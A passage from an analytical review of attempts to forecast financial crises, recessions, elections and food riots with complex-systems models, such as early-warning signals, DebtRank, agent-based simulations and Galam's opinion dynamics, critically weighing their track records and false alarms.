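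In data up to September 2015, Guttal and colleagues also found strongly rising variability in the NASDAQ and the German DAX, and wrote that if it continued for a few more months, it could indicate an impending crisis. Both indices fell until early 2016, then recovered and reached new highs. The statement was too hedged to count as a failed forecast, but treated as a warning, it would have been another false alarm.

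### Trends that appear by chance

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) applied a stricter analysis to Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash and the crisis of 2008. Its 36 tests combined six series of prices and market indicators, two lengths of history and three warning signs.

At first almost every trend looked statistically significant, though many ran in the wrong direction. This happened because researchers calculate these warning signs in a moving window, and each window shares nearly all its data with the one before, so the results drift up or down for long stretches even when nothing is changing. To allow for this, Diks and colleagues reshuffled the daily returns into 1,000 artificial histories and checked how often those produced an equally strong trend.

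Only two of the 36 results were significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, so they are practically no evidence of slowing down. One was an artefact of how the software grouped the data. The other was a rise in autocorrelation over the last 200 trading days before Black Monday, with a 4.5% probability of arising by chance. Over the last 500 trading days, autocorrelation fell. The researchers also found no reliable rise in variance, which they attribute partly to using shorter windows than Guttal and colleagues.

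Diks and colleagues suggest some reasons markets might behave differently from lakes or ice sheets. Share prices have no stable level to return to, so today's price is already almost perfectly correlated with yesterday's, leaving little room for the correlation to rise. Traders may also react to a warning by selling, which could bring the crisis forward.

More recent data have not confirmed the idea. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, found no trend in autocorrelation before 20% falls in S&P 500 shares between 2019 and 2024, and only a weak one in volatility. However, Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, found slowing down in prices before five of seven crashes in bitcoin futures. The other two followed sudden news about tariffs, so there was no gradual approach to detect.

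That division makes sense, but Garcia Seuma thought of it after seeing the seven crashes and presents it as a hypothesis. An earlier idea had already failed. Before the record crash of October 2025, slowing down appeared in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in prices, while the same analysis of the August 2024 crash found almost exactly the reverse. Garcia Seuma also compared one signal, a fall in the variability of order flow, with 300 ordinary moments in the market. The signal preceded all six crashes with data, but before two of them it was no stronger than in many ordinary periods. Garcia Seuma did not make this comparison for the price signal, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

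### Machine-learning detectors

Researchers can train a program to find a warning sign instead of choosing one themselves. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, a 2023 study, describes a program trained on data from simple equations that pass through tipping points. The program then recognised a real tipping point in beating clusters of chick heart cells. Du Plessis and colleagues report that such programs can give earlier warnings than critical slowing down, but remain prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data. Financial crises are therefore hard for these programs, because there are few of them and each differs from the last.

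*Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) tests a detector of market falls of more than 10% within 90 days. The detector flagged all ten dangerous periods in the test data, but it also flagged about half of the 54 quiet periods, so only 28% of its alarms were correct. In the COVID crash, it nearly always ranked safe periods as riskier than dangerous ones. In the 2022 downturn, it did no better than chance.

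Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more crises. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measures this trade-off for rare episodes in individual securities. The system caught 11.5% of episodes at 0.6 false alerts per security per year, 24% at 1.0, and 42.5% at 1.6, typically about six trading days ahead. At the middle setting, someone watching 500 securities would get roughly 500 false alerts a year and still miss about three-quarters of the episodes. *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, flagged all four crises in data not used to set its threshold, but the paper acknowledges that the alarm sounded too often before two of them to show real warning skill.

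At the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) tested a machine learning method in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*. They averaged the predictions of many decision trees to forecast extreme conditions in American markets for government debt, currencies and short-term lending, and compared the results with a baseline forecast that used only each indicator's own past. The trees cut the prediction error by up to 27%, mostly at horizons of three to twelve months. Gelos (2025), in a speech called *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets*, noted that they performed poorly for government debt.

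Gelos also described a neural network he and his colleagues had built to predict disruption in currency markets 60 working days ahead. Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues report in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025) that the network signalled the banking turmoil of March 2023, which was not in its training data. It gave no warning of the COVID turmoil, although that episode was in its training data, because markets had shown no sign of it beforehand. Gelos stressed that false alarms matter most to supervisors, but he gave no false-alarm rate for the network.

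A warning system can raise very few false alarms if its user gives up on advance warning. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes rules for detecting American recessions that work well even when left as they would have stood in 1985. They detected all four recessions between 1990 and 2020 and gave false alarms during only one slowdown. On average, their first signal came a month after the recession began but six months before the official announcement. Although the rules detect recessions rather than forecast them, they are very useful to a government deciding when to cut taxes.

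### How losses spread from bank to bank

None of these signals can show which bank would bring down others if it failed. For that, researchers need to know who has lent to whom. The best-known measure is DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in *DebtRank: Too Central to Fail?* (2012). The calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide each loan between two banks by the lender's equity, the capital that absorbs its losses. This gives the share of its equity that the lender would lose if the borrower repaid nothing.
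2. Choose a bank and set its distress to 100%.
3. Raise each lender's distress by the borrower's distress multiplied by the share from step 1.
4. Repeat for the newly distressed banks, letting each bank pass on losses only once so that they do not circulate forever.
5. Weight every other bank's final distress by its share of the system's total value, and add up the results.

Suppose bank A fails. Bank B has equity of 50 and has lent 30 to A. Bank C has equity of 40 and has lent 8 to A and 20 to B. Bank D has equity of 50 and has lent 10 to C.

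| Share of equity lost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 1 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Round 2 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 4% |

In the second round, C writes off 60% of its loan to B because B's distress is 60%. That costs C 12, or another 30% of its equity. If B, C and D make up 25%, 20% and 15% of the system's value, A's DebtRank is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.15, or about 0.26.

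The write-off in the second round is the most debatable step, because B is still solvent. In older models, lenders lose nothing until a borrower defaults, and A would score only 0.19. That seems too lenient, since a weakened bank's debt loses value before the bank fails. But writing off 60% of a loan to a bank that still has capital is very harsh. The rule that each bank passes on losses only once instead understates the damage, because C passes on its first loss to D but not its second, larger one. Marco Bardoscia and colleagues removed this restriction in 2015, and their version would raise D's loss from 4% to 10%.

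Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that had borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes during the financial crisis. At the peak of the crisis, all 22 were central enough to endanger a large part of the system. The analysis was retrospective because the Federal Reserve published details of the loans only after the worst was over. The researchers also had to use shareholdings as a stand-in for the banks' loans to one another, which were secret.

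There seems to be no dated forecast of a banking crisis based on DebtRank. The nearest thing to an advance warning from a bank network was found only after the crisis, by Tiziano Squartini, Iman van Lelyveld and Diego Garlaschelli in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (2013). They examined loans between Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008 and found that the pattern of lending began to change in 2005, three years before the crisis. But this gradual change appeared only when they allowed for differences in how many partners each bank had. In a simpler comparison, the network appeared to change abruptly in 2008, too late to be useful as a warning. The early signal also disappeared when they reconstructed the network from partial data, which is often all that regulators have.

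A high reading can also last for years without a crisis. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues used DebtRank to estimate the expected losses from bank failures in Mexico, and found in 2015 that they were up to four times as high as before the financial crisis. Mexico had no systemic banking crisis in the following decade. Poledna and colleagues had not predicted one, but its absence suggests that DebtRank is better for estimating how far a bank failure would spread than for predicting when one will happen.

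Regulators mostly use such models for that narrower purpose. In a stress test, they choose a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculate how much each bank would lose. Some then add the losses that banks would pass on to one another. Bank of England researchers did this with a model related to DebtRank in *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (2017), and found that these extra losses had become much smaller since 2008. International rules also require the largest banks to hold extra capital based on a score. Connections to other institutions make up a fifth of that score, but regulators calculate this part from simple totals, not DebtRank.

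A stress test is limited by its scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates near zero, and the bank was not yet among those tested. Its loans from other banks had little to do with its failure, so a network model would probably not have revealed the danger either.

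### Simulating an economy firm by firm

Agent-based models simulate individual people, firms or banks that follow rules and interact. For decades economists used them mainly to show how booms and crashes could arise. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes a 1974 model that could fit American economic statistics for 1967 to 1970, but few later models made much use of real data until recent years. The most influential of the recent data-based models comes from *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), by Poledna and colleagues.

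One model simulates Austria's economy at full scale, with 8.8 million agents. The modellers use official statistics to set how many firms each industry has, what they buy from one another, and how many people they employ. In each simulated quarter, firms estimate demand, set prices, hire workers, buy materials and borrow from a bank. Households spend part of their income, and firms that cannot pay their debts go bankrupt. The modellers add up the results to get GDP. Because the simulation involves chance, they run it 500 times and use the average as the forecast.

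The out-of-sample test covered forecasts of GDP, inflation, household consumption and investment from one quarter to three years ahead. The simulation was competitive with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables, and with the kind of model central banks traditionally use, in which households and firms plan ahead and markets settle into balance. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents a faster version of the software, highlights the simulation's short-term forecasts.

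It was impressive that such a complex simulation could keep up with the central-bank models at all, but the result is limited as evidence about crises for two reasons. First, the simulated firms forecast demand by extrapolating from the past with a simple statistical rule, so some of the accuracy may come from that rule and not from the interactions between agents. Second, the central-bank models are fairly weak competitors. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) reports that earlier studies found them no more accurate than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter.

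Jaraiz tested a much smaller simulation, with about 2,000 workers and a single table of what each industry buys from the others. Its forecasts of Austria's annual growth from 2011 to 2019 missed by 1.22 percentage points on average. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, the average error was 0.42 points, slightly below the 0.48 points for Austria's best professional forecaster.

The figure for all nine years is the one to compare with a baseline, because nobody knows in advance which years will be normal. Austria's economy grew by between 0% and 3% in each of the nine years. A constant forecast of 2%, roughly the average since the mid-1990s, would have missed by about 0.9 points, less than the simulation did. For Germany, the simulation overestimated growth by 3.7 points on average. Jaraiz reports this and attributes it to the country's dependence on exports.

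*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extends Poledna's approach to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also adds housing markets and a more detailed credit market, both of which matter for crises like that of 2008.

### Forecasting the lockdown slump

In May 2020, Anton Pichler, Doyne Farmer and colleagues made a much bolder forecast in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, which predicted how far the lockdown would reduce British output. Their model closely resembles an agent-based model but simulates 55 industries instead of individual firms.

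They first estimated how much labour each industry would lose, based on which jobs people could do from home and which the government considered essential. They also estimated how far demand would fall. Then they asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could not do without. A steel plant cannot run without iron, for example, but it can manage for a while without restaurants or consultants. The model followed production day by day as firms ran down their stocks and shortages spread to their customers.

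| Forecast or outcome | British GDP in April–June 2020, compared with the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Pichler, Farmer and colleagues | −21.5% |
| Bank of England | about −30% |
| Median of other institutions and firms | −16.6% |
| First official estimate, August 2020 | −22.1% |

This was a dated forecast of an extreme event, and it missed by 0.6 points when the Bank of England missed by about eight. But it was a single number for a single quarter, and some of its precision was probably luck, because errors in different industries can cancel out in the total. The model also had a clear advantage over methods that extrapolate from the past, which contained no lockdowns. It could calculate the effects of closing particular industries from what they make and buy.

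Jaraiz's simulation could not have predicted the pandemic. Using data for 2019, it forecast ordinary growth for Austria in 2020. When Jaraiz added the pandemic's effects by hand, simulated output fell by 4.6%, compared with an actual fall of 6.6%. The second simulation result is useful for planning because it estimates how a pandemic would affect output, but it doesn't indicate how likely a pandemic is.

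Central banks are adopting the models mainly for questions of this kind. The Bank of Canada has built one called CANVAS to support its projections and explore alternative scenarios. The Bank of Italy has worked on the BeforeIT software, and a Bank of England economist also contributed to it. Jaraiz also cites 2026 work by Cars Hommes and Poledna that extends the approach to crisis forecasting. Hommes was one of the economists who tested critical slowing down.

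A financial crisis might be more predictable than a pandemic, because the debts and bankruptcies behind it are already part of the simulated economy. Each quarter, modellers could publish the share of runs that end in a slump, then check whether slumps are more common when that share is high. However, Jaraiz discards runs that end in mass bankruptcy or runaway inflation, since they usually mean that the simulation has failed to settle down. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict normal growth, but the remaining runs cannot be used to estimate the probability of a crash.

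## Opinion-dynamics models and election forecasts

Models of public opinion need only a few numbers, but hardly anyone has measured them. The French physicist Serge Galam has nevertheless used such models to forecast elections and referendums since the 1990s. He has one clear success, a forecast that French voters would reject the European constitution in 2005, and one clear failure, a forecast that Donald Trump would win in 2020. His other forecasts were either too general to be proved wrong or compatible with more than one result. Researchers who fit related models to real votes have mostly described past elections instead of forecasting new ones.

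### Majority rule with biased ties

In Galam's model, everyone supports one of two options, such as Yes or No in a referendum. People meet in small random groups, like colleagues at lunch, and everyone in a group adopts the majority view. They then form new groups and repeat the process until voting day. A group with an even number of members can be tied. Galam assumes that a tie leaves everyone in doubt, so a shared prejudice determines which option they adopt. For example, a tied group will tend to keep the status quo when considering a reform, but choose the new product when considering a gadget.

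For groups of four, Galam's *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (2020) gives the rule

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)²

Here p is an option's share of support before a round of discussion, p' is its share afterwards, and k is the probability that a tied group chooses it. The three terms cover groups with four supporters, groups with three, and tied groups that choose the option. If the option loses every tie, k is 0 and the last term disappears.

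Suppose 70% of voters favour a reform that loses every tie. About 41% of the groups of four have three supporters and one opponent, and those opponents, 10% of the population, change sides. But 26% of groups are tied, and the supporters in them, 13% of the population, abandon the reform. Another 2% of the population are lone supporters who give in to three opponents. Support therefore falls to 65% in the first round, then to 57%, 42% and 20% in the next three.

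With k at 0, support holds steady (p' = p) at 0%, at 100%, and where 3p² − p − 1 = 0, which gives p = (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. The last value is the tipping point. A reform gains support in every round if it starts above 77% and loses support if it starts below, so its opponents need only about 23% at the start to win.

The result is ingenious because it shows how open debate could turn a large majority into a minority even if neither side campaigns better. A poll taken at the start would not predict the reversal. But the tipping point depends heavily on the assumptions. The table combines the formula for groups of four with values for mixed groups from Galam's *The Trump Phenomenon* (2016).

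| Assumption | Support the disfavoured option needs at the start |
|---|---|
| Groups of three, so no ties | 50% |
| Groups of four, a quarter of ties won | 67% |
| Groups of one to five in equal proportions, all ties lost | 72% |
| Groups of four, all ties lost | 77% |
| Groups of one to four in equal proportions, all ties lost | 85% |

A reform with 70% support would thus fail if it lost every tie but succeed if it won a quarter of them. A forecaster would have to know how often tied groups of friends choose each side, and pollsters don't ask about that.

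The timing is also uncertain. Brazil reports Galam's estimate that a round takes between a few days and two weeks, and that rounds get shorter as the vote approaches. The fall from 70% to 20% could therefore take two weeks or two months, which might change the result of a referendum.

Majority rule only sometimes describes well how people change their minds. The psychologist Mirta Galesic and the physicist Daniel Stein tested it against surveys of 80 students in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It worked best for habits such as exercising and eating salad. On scientific questions, the students were more likely to follow someone they considered an expert.

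### Stubborn and contrary voters

The basic model ends in unanimity. In *Can sociophysics becomes a predictive social tool?*, a 2006 set of slides, Galam follows 33 people who start 22 to 11 in favour of a reform and, after three meals, all oppose it. Real electorates don't become unanimous, and Galam has added two kinds of people to the model who prevent this.

"Inflexibles" take part in discussions but never change their minds. If only one side has them, and they make up a share a of the population, the rule for groups of three is

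p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)²

The last term counts inflexibles who keep their opinion when outnumbered by two opponents. Without inflexibles, the tipping point is 50%. At a = 10%, it falls to about 44%. Once a exceeds about 17%, the tipping point disappears, and the side with the inflexibles wins no matter how few other supporters it starts with.

When both sides have inflexibles, tiny differences can decide the result. In one of Galam's examples with groups of four, each side has 30% inflexibles and the first option wins 51% of ties. That option settles at 51% of the vote, but if the other side's inflexibles rise to 31%, it settles at 49% and loses.

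Very different societies can also produce the same result. Galam gets a dead heat with 36% inflexibles on one side and 41% on the other if the side with 36% wins 66% of ties. He also gets one with 36% and 35% if the side with 36% wins 46% of ties. We therefore cannot tell from an election result which combination of stubbornness and prejudice produced it.

"Contrarians" deliberately oppose whatever the majority around them prefers. According to Galam's 2008 review, a few contrarians keep a minority from disappearing, but above a threshold they push every contest towards 50–50. For groups of three, the threshold is one person in six. Galam used contrarians to explain near-ties such as the American election of 2000. If contrarians oppose the leader in the polls instead of the majority in their own group, support moves chaotically around 50%.

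With these additions, the model can produce a landslide, a minority's comeback or a dead heat, which makes it useful for exploring how debates might unfold. To forecast a particular vote, however, Galam has to choose the model's parameter values before he knows the result.

### The forecasts from 2005 to 2017

Galam gave no dates for the events in his earliest forecasts. In 1997 and 1998, he described in French newspapers how the far-right National Front could come to power, and in 2004 he predicted that more elections would end close to 50–50. In his slides, he counts the party's place in the 2002 presidential run-off as partial confirmation of the first forecast, and close elections in Germany and Italy as confirmation of the second, but he concedes that predictions without a date or place are not convincing. He was less cautious in 2016, when he listed the National Front's 2002 result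 among events that sociophysics had "successfully predicted".

The table shows his better-known forecasts, none of which came with a probability. He may have made others, especially since 2020. He has continued to develop the model, for example in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025), which deals with hidden prejudices and contrarians.

| Vote | What Galam said beforehand | Source of the numbers | Result |
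|---|---|---|---|
| French referendum, May 2005 | Three months before: No will win | Threshold estimated from conversations, support from polls | No won with 55% |
| Brexit referendum, June 2016 | Twelve years before: open debate would turn most member countries against the EU | None for Britain | Leave won with 52% |
| US election, November 2016 | Eleven weeks before: Trump can win if he awakens prejudices common to both parties | Illustrative values | Trump won |
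| French run-off, May 2017 | Over two weeks before: turnout could let Marine Le Pen win | Assumed turnout rates | Le Pen lost with 34% |
| US election, November 2020 | In the last weeks: Trump will win | Personal estimates | Trump lost |

The 2005 forecast is the best of these because it has a definite date and could easily have failed. Using what he calls "rudimentary investigation" in his slides, along with conversations with many people, Galam estimated that the No side needed to start with only about 15% support to win through debate. He told *Le Monde* on 26 February that No would win, although polls had Yes far ahead and he did not believe the result himself. The journalist warned him that he would lose all credibility.

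It is less clear how much the model contributed. The slides put support for No at 15% in one place and at 30% to 35% in others. At 15%, No would have been at the threshold, where the model cannot identify a winner. Galam had also pointed out in 2002 that the Yes side's large lead in France's 1992 referendum on the Maastricht treaty shrank until the treaty barely passed. Someone who expected the same again would have forecast a close vote in 2005 without the model. The polls also identified the winner, though late, with No leading consistently in the final weeks.

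In 2004, Galam made the broader claim that open debate in "most of the involved countries" would turn even a huge majority in favour of the European Union into a huge majority against it. Four countries held referendums on the European constitution in 2005. France and the Netherlands rejected it, though the majority against it in France was not huge. Spain approved it with 77% of the vote and Luxembourg with 57%. Galam had not specified how much debate was needed, so a defender could reply that Spain, where only 42% voted, never had enough.

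Galam later cited the same passage as having anticipated Brexit, although it mentions neither Britain nor a date. Brexit also fits the model less well than the French vote does. If ties favour the status quo, French voters should have leaned towards rejecting a new treaty, but British voters should have leaned towards staying in the EU. To predict Leave, Galam would have to assume that hostility to the EU outweighed the preference for the status quo. He told Nautilus (*The Social Physics of Trump's Shock Tactics*, 2016) that many people had held such prejudices. That may be true, but he had not measured them before the vote.

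For Trump's first campaign, Galam added a new mechanism. In the model, Trump loses supporters when he says something outrageous, but angry voters start arguing about it. The outrage also awakens a "frozen" prejudice, so ties that used to go against Trump now go his way. If his remaining support is above the new, lower tipping point, the arguments gradually bring people over to him. Galam devised this mechanism after the model had initially pointed to Trump's defeat in the Republican primaries. He changed his assumption about ties after visiting the United States in March 2016.

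A very small difference in support can change the model's forecast. In one example, Trump wins if an outrageous statement reduces his support to 16.4% but loses if it reduces it to 16.2%. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about two points, could not distinguish between the two cases. The example also implies that support should collapse after an outrageous statement and then slowly recover. Researchers could look for this pattern in polls, but Galam does not compare his curves with any polling data.

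Galam forecast that Trump could win in November 2016 if he awakened prejudices that Democrats and Republicans shared, but would be "doomed to fail" if he kept to those that had worked in the primaries. Galam did not explain how an observer could tell which kind Trump was awakening. Two weeks before the election, Nautilus reported that Galam, based on what he had seen of the debates, did not think Trump had much chance of winning.

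After Trump won, *Le Figaro* published an interview with Galam headlined *Comment j'ai prévu Trump* ("How I predicted Trump") (Galam and Jaigu, 2017). In 2020 Galam wrote that he had predicted the victory, but then added, "More precisely, I did not predict his victory", and explained that he had shown why infuriating millions of people was a winning strategy. The second description is accurate, because he had offered an interesting explanation of how Trump might win but by late October expected him to lose, as most pollsters did.

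In 2017, Galam warned that Le Pen could beat Emmanuel Macron. *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* (Galam, 2018) reports that his opinion model agreed with the polls that she would lose. But he thought many voters who disliked both candidates would tell pollsters they supported Macron and then stay at home or spoil their ballots. If a share x of Le Pen's supporters and a share y of Macron's cast valid votes, Le Pen wins when her support exceeds y/(x + y). With x at 90% and y at 65%, she would need only 42%.

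Journalists reported the warning with different degrees of certainty. McIntyre (2017) wrote in *French election* that Le Pen "could still" become president, while SBS's *Voter 'aversion' to French presidential candidates could give Le Pen the win* began by saying that Galam had predicted her victory.

Le Pen was at 38% in the polls two days before the vote and received 33.9%. If the polls had measured support correctly, her supporters were about 16% less likely than Macron's to cast a valid vote. Galam concluded that the abstention he had predicted happened, but at Le Pen's expense. This conclusion is too generous to his prediction, because he had warned that abstention would hurt Macron. He had also expected Le Pen to lose, so either result would have matched something he had said.

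The forecasts also rely on different mechanisms: biased ties in 2005, frozen prejudices in 2016, abstention in 2017 and mainly inflexibles in 2020. Each may have mattered in its own election, but a modeller who can choose the mechanism for every new case has a lot of freedom, and a success with one mechanism is not evidence for the others.

### Explaining the 2020 miss

Galam thought that by 2020 Trump's statements no longer shocked anyone, so they would not activate voters' frozen prejudices. The result would depend on each side's inflexibles and on which candidate benefited from ties. Galam had no data on either. He reasoned that not everyone who firmly opposed Trump would firmly support Joe Biden, that Trump's rallies were making his supporters more stubborn, and that his recovery from Covid would appeal to voters who liked a show of strength. He concluded from these impressions that Trump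 had the advantage in enough swing states to win.

Galam deserves credit for publishing the failed forecast with a discussion of what had gone wrong. The referees' reports arrived after the election, and he could have withdrawn the paper.

Galam argued that the model had nearly been right. If about 21,500 Biden voters in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had chosen Trump, the electoral college would have tied at 269 votes each, and the House of Representatives would probably have picked Trump. Galam wrote that a huge Biden victory would have called the model into question, but a narrow one showed only that he had misjudged the inputs. He had assumed slightly more inflexibles for Trump, "while in reality it has been the opposite". In a July 2021 talk, he said that the model had "proven robust".

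The narrowness of Trump's defeat in 2020 is a poor defence of Galam's failed forecast. The same reasoning would make his claimed success in 2016 almost a failure, since Trump won that election by fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Galam is right that many polls exaggerated Biden's lead in 2020, but unlike his forecast, they had the correct winner.

The claim about inflexibles is a bigger problem. No survey had shown that Biden had more of them. Galam inferred this from the result, so it cannot also explain the result. A referee objected that he should have estimated the parameters from real data and called this "a very weak point of the paper". Galam replied that such data did not exist and that the weakness lay in researchers' limited knowledge of voters' psychology. His reply describes the field fairly, but the lack of data is also a good reason not to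 predict a winner.

The way Galam has used the model makes it nearly impossible to refute. Before the 2020 vote, he wrote that a wrong forecast would mean either that he had missed an important feature or that his estimates were off, and neither would count against the majority rule. Because the model is so sensitive near 50%, a small change to the estimates will explain any close result.

The model could still be tested properly. A survey could ask voters whether anything would change their minds, and experiments with small groups could measure how people resolve ties. Galam could then publish these values and use them to predict which way the polls would move in each state over the next month. Fifty such predictions would be much more informative than one predicted winner every four years. If support moved in the wrong direction in most states, that would be strong evidence against the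 majority rule.

### Models fitted to real votes

Physicists who start from election data usually use the voter model, in which each person copies the opinion of one randomly chosen contact. Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) observed in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* that theorists had studied the model extensively without examining whether it could describe real opinions.

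The researchers put simulated voters in American counties and used census data on commuting to decide who met whom, with half of all contacts at home and half at work. Voters copied the opinions of people they met, but sometimes imperfectly, and this noise represented the media, personal choice and other influences. Too little noise made the counties more and more alike, while too much made nearby counties stop resembling each other. The researchers chose a level that kept the spread of county results at about 11 percentage points, as in real presidential elections from 1980 to 2012.

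In both the simulation and real elections, the similarity between counties fades slowly with distance. This pattern was not used to set the model's noise, so reproducing it is better evidence for the model than a close fit to the data that were.

They also started the simulation from the 2000 results and ran it forward to 2004. For each county, they divided the predicted gap from the national average by the actual gap. In 80% of cases, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.5. If a county was really 10 points more Democratic than the country, the model would typically have predicted a gap of 6 to 15 points. For a congressional district with the same actual gap, the range was 9 to 11 points.

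Most places vote much as they did four years earlier, so the natural baseline for these figures is to repeat each county's result from 2000. The main text includes no such comparison. The baseline may well be hard to beat, because Fernández-Gracia and colleagues found that county results drift rather like a random walk, and the best forecast of a pure random walk is its latest value. They also set the model's noise and speed using elections from the whole period, so the 2004 test was not entirely out of sample.

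The model's errors are also not comparable with those of national polls, because it predicts how far each county will be from the national average, but not the average itself. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues state that the model is "not aimed at predicting the winning party".

Stubborn people affect the voter model and Galam's model differently. In the voter model, everyone else copies random contacts, and average support settles at each side's share of the stubborn people. If 6% of the population stubbornly supports one option and 4% the other, the split is 60 to 40 on average. With the same stubborn shares in Galam's model with groups of three, the first option would end up with about 96% if it started above 49%, and about 6% if it started below. The same survey of stubborn voters could therefore produce two different forecasts, depending on whether the model assumes people follow the majority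 of a group or copy one person.

A model fitted separately to each of many elections can match all the results without forecasting any of them. *Voting Contagion* (2016) covers county votes for president from 1920 to 2012 and reproduces the full range of results by letting peer influence vary between states and over time. The model is useful for describing how strongly people seem to have influenced each other, but to forecast the next election, a researcher would first need to predict the future strength of that influence.

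Influence between voters is also hard to separate from shared circumstances. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018), which uses results from 3,105 counties, gives a benchmark. If people voted independently, the variance of random swings in a county's result would be inversely proportional to its population. Larger swings mean that voters moved together, but they may have done so because they persuaded one another or because the same event affected them, such as a factory closing.

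*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (Volkening, Linder and colleagues, 2018) adapts a model from epidemiology. It treats undecided voters as healthy people and support for each party as a spreading infection, and uses polls to set how fast people move between the groups. A follow-up, *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024), looks at the timing of polls and the records of polling firms.

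This approach solves Galam's main problem, because polls supply the numbers. The infection model should therefore be compared with an average of the same polls. If it only matches that average, its accuracy comes from the polls and doesn't show whether opinions spread like diseases. It would have to beat the average over several elections to show that the equations help.

Better measurement may improve election forecasts more than better equations would. Before the 2018 congressional elections, Galesic asked Americans how they would vote and how people in their social circle would vote. The answers about social circles gave the Democrats a lead of 9 points, while the answers about people's own votes gave them 12. The actual lead was 8.6. This was one election, but adding the social-circle question had also seemed to improve forecasts for the 2016 American and 2017 French elections.

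In 2020, Galesic criticized earlier sociophysics for designing many of its models without reference to measurements of real social groups. Starnini and colleagues described a shortage of data in 2025, which suggests that this has not changed much.

Exceptions include a study of 260 polls from 59 countries by the physicist Hernán Makse and colleagues. They looked at the share of people who rated their country's economy as "very bad". In several European countries, including Spain, that share rose disproportionately after 2009, as would happen at a tipping point. Their model reproduced such cascades only when it included stubborn people. But the European debt crisis was under way, so many Spaniards may have been reacting to the economy itself rather than to other people's opinions.

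### Why elections are an easier test

Elections suit these models much better than crises do. The date is fixed, there are usually two likely outcomes, and polls show roughly how much support each side has. A few correct forecasts in a row are therefore weak evidence of skill. The historian Allan Lichtman, whose checklist of 13 "keys" Galam cites, predicted Trump's victory in 2016 and Biden's in 2020, but wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024.

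A model can score impressively partly because many of the cases are easy to predict. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes a model that political scientists built from presidential approval and state economies. It picked the right winner in 49 of the 50 states in 2020, but assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2016 would have given the right winner in 45. The model's 2024 forecast was more useful than any of Galam's in one respect, because it gave a probability. Using data from 100 days before the election, it gave Harris a 25% chance of winning. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.06, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Repeated forecasts of this kind would eventually show whether the probabilities are reliable.

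Galam's method relies on features of elections that revolts and bank runs mostly lack. He would have no reliable poll to start from, since people who oppose a regime often hide it. His model also excludes outside events once the debate has begun. If something important happens, he takes a new poll and starts again, which is reasonable in an election campaign but not when the event itself may set off the crisis. Revolts and bank runs also have no voting day, so even a modeller who knew the tipping point would not know how many rounds of discussion were left.

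## Food-price thresholds for riots and the statistics of war

Riots and wars, unlike elections, have no scheduled date, so a forecaster has to predict either when one will start or how often they happen. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam and his colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute used the world price of food to try to predict when riots would start. Lewis Fry Richardson and Aaron Clauset tried to predict how often wars happen by counting wars of different sizes. The counts have held up better, although they cannot be used to identify the next war.

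### How Bar-Yam's group found the threshold

In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) compared news reports of food riots with the Food Price Index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The index tracks the export prices of cereals, meat, dairy products, vegetable oils and sugar, and was then scaled so that its average for 2002 to 2004 was 100. More than 60 food riots broke out in 30 countries in 2008, when the index was near a peak. The index then fell, before climbing to a higher peak around the start of the Arab Spring. Lagi and colleagues set the threshold at 210 because most of the unrest came when the index was above that level.

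They argue that people put up with a bad government as long as it provides basic security. Once poor families cannot afford food, they have little to lose, and any incident can set off a revolt. The protesters then raise their other grievances, which hides the original cause. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a protest about corruption or police brutality counts in its favour whenever food is expensive.

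Lagi and colleagues put the probability that the food riots clustered above 210 by chance at less than one in ten million. This figure is much too low, because they chose the threshold after seeing when the riots happened, and most of the riots belong to a single price peak, so they are not independent evidence. Five riots came at lower prices. The researchers attribute three to local causes, such as floods in India, and call the other two early effects of rising prices. Journalists may also be more likely to call a disturbance a food riot when food prices are already in the news.

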